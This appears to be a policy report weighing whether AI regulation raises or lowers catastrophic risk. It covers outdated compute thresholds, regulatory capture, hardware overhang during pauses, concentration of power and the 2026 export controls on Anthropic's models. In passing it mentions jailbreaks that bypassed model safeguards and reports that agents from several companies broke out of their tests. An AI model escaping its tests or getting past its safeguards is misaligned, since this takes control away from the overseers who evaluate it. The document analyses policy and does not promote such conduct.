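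Companies have poor incentives too. When a commenter asked Tabarrok why anyone would trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit, he replied that owners often look further ahead than politicians. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer bears that loss, whereas most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

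Bad incentives might produce a useless rule, and a useless rule wastes money without making AI more dangerous. To argue that repeal would make AI safer, critics need to show how the rule creates danger and that it creates more than it prevents.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Regulators can rarely measure danger directly, so they use a proxy, such as the computing power used to train a model. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases in which proxies failed. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary machines soon passed that limit, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised it to 85 billion. By then, buyers could outperform most supercomputers by linking cheap computers together, but limits of this kind stayed in force until 2006. A 1992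 law on home taping regulated digital tape recorders in detail but left out computer hard drives, and the MP3 player made it obsolete within six years.

Thresholds for AI become outdated in the same way. The cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As costs fall, a fixed threshold covers more harmless models, while developers learn to build dangerous ones below it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system.

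An outdated threshold usually doesn't change the danger, and adds to it only if developers choose something riskier to stay below the threshold or people stop worrying about the models it misses. Companies do design products around thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. But the Commerce Department banned the modified chips a year later, under a rule that took effect within a week of its announcement.

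A bad threshold is less of a problem where officials can change it without a new law, as the EU's AI Office largely can. The problem hardly affects safety institutes, which can choose what to test. A bad threshold does much more harm in a licensing law, where it determines what anyone may build, than in a disclosure law, where it means that some reports are missing.

### Rules that favour a worse design

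A rule could also steer developers towards a more dangerous kind of system. Nobody knows whether models that learn mainly by predicting human text are easier to control than models shaped by long reinforcement learning, which learn whatever earns a reward. If they are, a limit on text prediction, the first stage of training, would push companies towards the riskier reinforcement learning. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed could have this effect, because they rely partly on a measurement taken before reinforcement learning begins. A better limit could cover both stages.

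In one story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a government agency rations computing power. It approves requests from large AI companies and defence contractors, whose projects fit its forms, but refuses a small team that wants to do a harmless study of how models work inside. The story's commentary and Tabarrok both compare this to the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of projects. Oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Environmental campaigners won that law, but it now slows the replacement of fossil fuels.

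No AI law is known to have had this effect, but one proposal would. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause has companies use all their computing power to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes this rule as setting the share for safety research at zero. Companies could instead move computing power from capability research to safety research, but inspectors would then have to check that the work really was safety research.

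This objection barely applies to disclosure laws and voluntary tests, because they don't forbid any design. An institute could still have a similar but weaker effect if developers trained their models to do well on its tests.

### Paperwork instead of safety work

Another story follows Alice, a safety researcher who thinks her company's new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. The regulator won't approve the model until the company fixes the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice's manager tells her to work only on that.

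Compliance raises the risk in this way only if the law targets the wrong problem, the same scarce people have to do both jobs, and those people would otherwise be doing something more useful. The last condition is doubtful even in the story. Alice has already spent two months looking for dangerous abilities without finding any, and her manager's boss has lost patience. Without a regulator, the company might have released the model sooner.

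Politicians do target the wrong problems. Tabarrok quotes a 2023 hearing in which Sam Altman was reminded by Senator Richard Blumenthal of his own warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman had meant the effect on jobs. For someone worried about catastrophe, a later example is when the Trump administration instructed its institute to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

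Estimates of the compliance burden vary widely. From the New World, a newsletter critical of AI regulation, cites an estimate that a business might need up to 1,140 hours to comply with the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for frontier models. Winter and Bullock describe the same rule as requiring about five companies to each send an email every few months. The true figure is probably between the two, because the test results in each email take longer to prepare than the email takes to send. Even 1,140 hours is only about seven months' work for one person, and a frontier developer could hire someone to do it.

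No frontier developer is publicly known to have cut safety research to comply with a law. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. Detailed licensing conditions would take more of their time, and mistakes in those conditions would add to it. Voluntary tests also take staff time, but that time is spent finding and fixing weaknesses.

### False assurance

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid the cost of recertification, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's flight-control software. AI developers could do something similar under EU law because, as Winter and Bullock note, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

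A test that misses a danger raises the risk only if people relax by more than the test justifies. Suppose 100 dangerous models are about to reach the market, and checks by developers and customers would stop 40 of them, leaving 60. Now suppose an institute catches 30 of the 100 first. If everyone else stays as careful, their checks stop 40% of the remaining 70, and 42 get through. But if people trust the institute so much that their own checks stop only 10%, 63 get through, which is more than if the institute didn't exist. The break-even point is about 14%, so other people's checks would have to become almost two-thirds less effective before the institute did net harm.

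There is no public evidence of a drop like that. UK AISI does not declare models safe, and it has publicly reported breaking models' safeguards. The secret American reviews are more likely to mislead people. The public may hear that officials examined a model before its release, but not what they found, and may assume the officials approved it. Publishing bad results would correct much of this. Closing the institute would leave customers with only the developer's own assurances, which can also mislead them.

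Testing can also create danger directly, as it did in UK AISI's exercise of July 2026, but private testers had similar accidents.

### Weak rules that block better ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with this kind of policy, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires but want to try anyway because they think the alternative is worse. He shared some of the critics' fears, though, and thought the popular approach of testing models and fixing the problems was at high risk of regulatory capture and might end up restricting everyone except the biggest companies. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that supporters had written very little about how capture could increase the danger.

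A law that is weak, or shaped by the companies it regulates, could raise the risk by taking the place of a better one. Companies that have adapted to the law will defend it, and laws are hard to replace, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The most serious case is preemption, because a weak federal law could override stronger state laws and then stay unchanged for years.

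A weak law blocks a better one only if the better one could have passed, as Salib argued about the state bills. Likewise, repealing SB 53 would lower the risk only if it made a stricter law more likely, and there is no sign that it would.

In a later comment, Tabarrok argued that even campaigns for specific, well-designed rules can backfire. Environmental campaigners got the legal powers they asked for, but other interests then used those powers for their own purposes. Fear of AI can also win support for policies that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Kokotajlo responded by proposing rules that are hard to capture, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. He also thought a pause would be harder to capture than a complicated set of standards. On this view, the risk of capture is a stronger argument against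 elaborate licensing than against disclosure or a simple limit.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

If governments stopped companies from training more capable models while chipmakers carried on, companies could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. Capabilities might then jump, and researchers would have less time to study each new level than if development had never stopped. This is called a hardware overhang.

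*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that the overhang argument assumes that a side effect of a pause outweighs its main effect, buying time, and that believing this should require good evidence. One commenter on the essay estimated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The commenter cited a fourfold improvement between two graphics cards, but those came out about two years apart, and at that rate the improvement over three years would be only eightfold. Gan's models do assume 64-fold growth over three years, but that includes buying more chips as well as better ones.

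#### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid catching up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car set a record. Records then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

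AI Impacts suggests several reasons such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. American scientists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, for instance, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban, and chipmakers may improve their products more slowly if they lose some of their best customers.

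The last reason may not apply to AI, because companies would keep buying chips during a pause if they could still sell access to their existing models. Also, few of the technologies in the search depended on an input improving as quickly as computing power. The search is a good reason not to expect a jump by default, but it doesn't rule one out.

#### What companies do with the time

In Gan's equations, the effect of a pause depends heavily on its design. Suppose governments stop development for 12 months at the start of the 18-month race described earlier. Computing power keeps growing, so research is twice as fast when it resumes. If companies go back to their usual spending, they finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays them by only about five months. The danger of the last step in capability depends on how much researchers have learned about safety by that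 point.

| What companies do | Development time, excluding the pause | Danger of the last step (no pause = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | 100% |
| Serve only customers during the pause, then return to usual spending | 11 months | 107% |
| Move capability computing to safety during the pause, then return to usual spending | 11 months | 19% |
| Do the same, then keep to the original timetable and put the spare computing into safety | 18 months | 2% |

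The overhang argument is therefore right about the second row. Researchers learn half as fast during that pause and have less time afterwards, so the last step ends up slightly more dangerous. In the third row, they learn about four times as fast during the pause as in the second, which easily makes up for having less time afterwards.

The last row uses what Gan calls the replay identity. After a year's growth, a company can follow its original timetable with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for safety. So the build-up of hardware can make development safer if the rules still limit capability research after the pause.

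All these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research were a third as productive as Gan assumes, the 19% figure would rise to 58%.

Opponents of a pause doubt that governments would manage it this carefully. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes the overhang argument. Critics replied that nobody wants to lift a pause all at once and that it should lead to lasting international limits. The essay's author expected too few countries to agree, and asked whether a temporary pause that didn't lead to such limits would be worse than none.

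#### A shrinking warning time

Growing computing power also makes an international pause harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, but less than six if it did so after two years of growth in computing power. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring.

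In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, so an institute that made inspections cheaper could help a pause last. Gan also finds that some national limits can raise the danger worldwide if a foreign rival keeps racing. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up and would then have a very capable system.

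These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but they aren't reasons to close an institute or to repeal existing American or European law, which doesn't impose a pause.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock accept much of the critics' case, including that governments predict technology badly and that rigid rules outlast their usefulness. But they think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it. Agencies need years to hire experts and learn to handle sensitive information. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, while putting almost no barriers in developers' way for now. They call this approach "radical optionality".

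Their proposals include public disclosure, confidential reports to the government, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and easier hiring of technical experts. They would also write the American institute into law and give it more money. They argue that, given the stakes, a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

This approach avoids several of the objections. It involves no pause during which computing power could build up, and it doesn't require officials to choose between technical designs. An agency could update the definition of a frontier model without waiting for a legislature. Compliance should also take little of safety researchers' time, although audits would take more than reports.

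Audits and evaluations can give people false assurance even when they restrict nothing. Winter and Bullock answer four objections, but not this one. Publishing the limits of each test would help, as METR does when it lists evidence it could not discuss.

The approach also doesn't fully answer Tabarrok, because officials could misuse the new capacity. Bullock (2026) admits that libertarians may see the plan as giving the government new powers and promising that agencies won't invent reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers for this reason, and rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. But in 2026 the administration itself removed the American institute's director and stopped the institute's public reports. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade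 Commission at will, which makes an independent body of experts harder to build.

Governments still have to decide when to use the powers they have prepared. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, but they don't specify the condition. They published their essay in April 2026, before agents from several companies broke out of their tests. Some people will see those escapes as the sign to act, and others will see them as small failures that the companies have since fixed. Because new rules can take years, a government that waits for everyone to agree about the danger will probably act too late, however well it has prepared.

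## Who holds power over AI with and without formal oversight

A government that can oversee AI companies can also bully them, and some people fear that more than an AI accident. Others fear having no oversight of the companies, or oversight at a president's discretion. In each case, the danger is that a small group will use advanced AI to dominate everyone else.

### How AI could concentrate power

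Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but disastrous route to such domination. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals put AI companies under a separate, looser set of laws. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters to national security, they then become partners of the security services. Such a company could punish a country or business that depends on its AI by cutting off access.

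This route depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which makes a lasting monopoly harder. But Amodei argued in an August 2026 post on X that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips, and that these are roughly the same companies that make the best closed models.

Another of Carvalho's mechanisms would work even without a monopoly. Rulers and owners have always needed ordinary people to work and fight for them, and that need has supported public education and democracy. If machines can do the work and the fighting, the powerful have less reason to share anything. For example, Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that trained soldiers may refuse an illegal order, but an army of automated drones might obey it. He also fears a surveillance system that could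 infer every citizen's private thoughts from widely available data.

### Who decides

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a company may release a model | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | Chief executives and boards | Customers, staff, investors and general law |
| Presidential discretion | The president and a few officials | Elections, and courts if someone sues in time |
| Security agencies | Officials working mostly in secret | Internal rules and a few legislators with clearance |
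| Published rules | A regulator applying stated criteria | Courts, published findings and the legislature |

People who fear the state point out that a licence makes a company depend on officials' goodwill. An official can refuse an opponent a licence and give a technical reason that outsiders can't check. People who fear unregulated companies object that a few unelected executives are making decisions that affect everyone. Karpf thinks the public should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

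Companies can also restrain governments. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would have stopped agencies and government contractors from doing business with it. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, the company had refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans. Amodei's essay describes two similar abuses. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. But OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, so one company's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the Pentagon.

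A government's power over AI releases makes it more expensive for a company to refuse an official demand. Suppose a company earns $40 million a day from its best model, and refusing adds ten percentage points to the chance of an 18-day shutdown. Refusing then costs the company $72 million on average, so it may give in even if it expects a court to eventually rule the shutdown illegal.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

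On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off access for everyone.

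*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to this. David Sacks says that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic says the partner found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor software flaws. According to the company, the government had known about these flaws before the release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

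#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Officials had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

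The legal reasoning was also strained. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared such users could deploy the models, Reuters reported. That fear could justify blocking those users, but it does not obviously justify blocking civilians in countries such as Canada. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

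It is unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

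Commerce could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, as Anthropic has often complained. But the rules exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. A Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list would have given Commerce a stronger case, at least for the weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

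#### How the controls ended

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Three days later Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, writing that appropriate safeguards were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The episode lasted 18 days, much less than a lawsuit normally takes.

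The controls probably did little for safety. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, the controls gave Anthropic time to fix it without attackers using the model. But they also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair software flaws, and from some of the foreign researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak. Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival as a business. Other developers got no published standard they could follow to avoid the same controls.

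### Unwritten licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Sam Altman announced the limit as "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

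The best evidence for this view comes from the administration. At a House committee hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). A process that officials enforce by threatening to restrict companies' models isn't voluntary in the ordinary sense.

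The arrangement still differs from licensing by statute. No law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and officials who want to stop a release must find a legal power that applies. This makes the arrangement weaker in court than a statutory licence. It is also easier to abuse, because officials have no written criteria to follow.

The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats the same status. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under a secret framework.

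The administration argues that it faced an urgent danger and acted on evidence. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said assessment was the job of the Commerce Department's AI institute. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the law did not require it. Another member asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, and Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

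Urgency is a good reason to act before consulting widely, as when a model could help criminals attack a bank tonight, but it doesn't explain why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as well, and officials let OpenAI release it after a short delay. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI cooperated before its launch, while Anthropic, according to Sacks, refused a request after its own. The other explanation is retaliation, a suspicion Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged by celebrating the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, and this is a serious fault in the process even if officials acted honestly.

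Critics of the June order included libertarians and supporters of regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a law on AI. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear, limited and temporary power to restrict a model.

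The episode also weakens the argument that AI regulation should be repealed because it gives the government control over a decisive technology. The federal government already had enough control to shut down two leading models without an AI statute, using a law written for other purposes. Repealing California's SB 53 would not have prevented that. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general ask a court for a limited fine and gives nobody the power to block a release, so it adds very little to what a government could do to an opponent.

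### Regulatory capture in both directions

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he said its strategy was "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in November 2026 against Amodei's plan for compulsory testing and limits on speed. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models pays them once, but businesses that build many small custom models would pay them repeatedly.

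A fixed testing cost does favor large AI companies over start-ups. The $25 million a year that Scott Alexander assumed for catastrophic-risk testing is trivial for the largest companies, but it would equal half of a start-up's $50 million training budget. Requiring both to pay would remove the start-up as a competitor without making the large company much more careful.

Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, and the federal testing that Anthropic favours would be stricter for the most capable models. Amodei compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect weak people better than mob justice.

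An exemption for small companies answers Sacks's objection only if it keeps excluding them over time. In October he objected to a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He has a point, since a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every 18 months, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $3 million in six years. A revenue test like California's, or a threshold that an agency raises over time, would largely solve this. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can also be dangerous, especially when users can download and alter them, so a complete exemption carries risks too.

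Amodei's reply doesn't mention one advantage that Anthropic would keep. A rule modelled on a company's existing practices is easiest for that company to follow, and Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside it. Such a rule can still reduce the danger, even if it favours the company that proposed it.

In Gan's model of the race between AI companies, cutting the number of companies from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Regulatory capture that drove out a competitor could therefore make a loss of control less likely, but it would also leave the technology in fewer hands. Someone who mainly fears domination should count that as a serious drawback.

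Informal oversight can also be captured. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the June shutdown was an example. Amazon's chief executive reportedly gave the jailbreak findings to the treasury secretary in private, and the government acted on them without independent validation or a public written record. Amazon's motives are unclear because it competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in the company and supplies its computing power. The problem is that a company's access to a cabinet secretary could determine what happens to its competitor.

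The secret framework for voluntary reviews has a similar weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups from the left and right warned in their September letter that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable capture.

Rasser goes too far in claiming that a review agency created by statute would carry strictly less risk of capture than informal oversight. An agency's approval carries an authority that a phone call does not. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, for example, reassured airlines about a plane the agency did not understand. But people can investigate an agency's decisions and correct its methods, as they did with the FAA.

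Governments can also use oversight to control companies. A developer that needs official approval may change its model's political answers, drop its limits on military use or stop criticising the president. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". The Center for American Progress fears that the government could secretly demand changes to what a model may say before allowing its release. If several companies gave in, the government would gain influence over what millions of people read without passing a censorship law.

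### Designs that limit abuse

A law can separate the power to judge a model from the power to restrict it. Rasser wants a review agency with its own experts, and a narrow emergency power with strict time limits, written reasons and court review. Officials without such experts have to trust whichever company reaches them first, and they stretch laws meant for other purposes when they have no legal power to restrict a model.

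Fixed criteria make favouritism easier to see. In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up the other three. A political objection to a chatbot's answers would not be grounds for blocking it. The criteria must also apply to every comparable model. If such a rule had existed in June, officials who restricted Fable over a jailbreak would have had to test whether GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and either restrict both or explain the difference.

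Rasser also proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a fix and closer monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards could justify temporarily limiting access. The agency would conduct a 72-hour emergency review, then issue a temporary order if necessary. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and published its reasons within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours is realistic because staff would be checking one specific claim against earlier tests of the model. They couldn't do that for a model the agency had never tested, so the emergency power depends on routine testing.

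Judges can protect a company from an official's grudge, as they did when they temporarily blocked the Pentagon's sanctions. But they tend to defer to the government on national security, and even a fast case may come too late for a start-up that has lost its only product. Giving restrictions an automatic expiry date helps because they end even if the company has not won in court. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction, but Congress is rarely faster than the courts.

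Published findings let outsiders compare cases. The agency would have to leave out working attack methods until the developer had fixed the flaws they exploit, but it could name the risk, the test and the result. Rasser also proposes having several accredited evaluators compete, so that bribing or pressuring one group would not be enough to decide the outcome. But if developers choose their evaluator, they may pick the most lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from public funds.

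These protections depend on officials respecting them. Rasser wants fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, but the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission may let a president dismiss them anyway. The American institute's informal reporting to the White House shows how easily an administration can bring a technical body closer to its control. A determined president could still defy a statute, but he would have to break a published rule, and courts, staff and voters could object to that specific violation.

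Good protections could change the conclusion for someone who mainly fears a seizure of power. If that person assigns seven of the ten points of risk to a seizure, the hypothetical licensing law in the introduction adds about 0.7 points overall, because it raises the risk of a seizure by 15%. If courts, criteria and expiry dates limited that increase to 5%, the law would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

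#### Rules on the use of AI

Even a fair release process would not catch every attempt to seize power. None of the four risks in Amodei's testing proposal covers such attempts, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The proposal and the law might both fail to cover a chief executive who quietly used an unreleased model to gain political influence. Evaluators inside the company or employees might notice, and employees might report it if the law protected them.

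Rules on what governments may do with AI would address the danger more directly. Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that command them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. An AI safety institute could test whether such a system refuses an illegal order, but not if the army controlled the tests and kept the results to itself.
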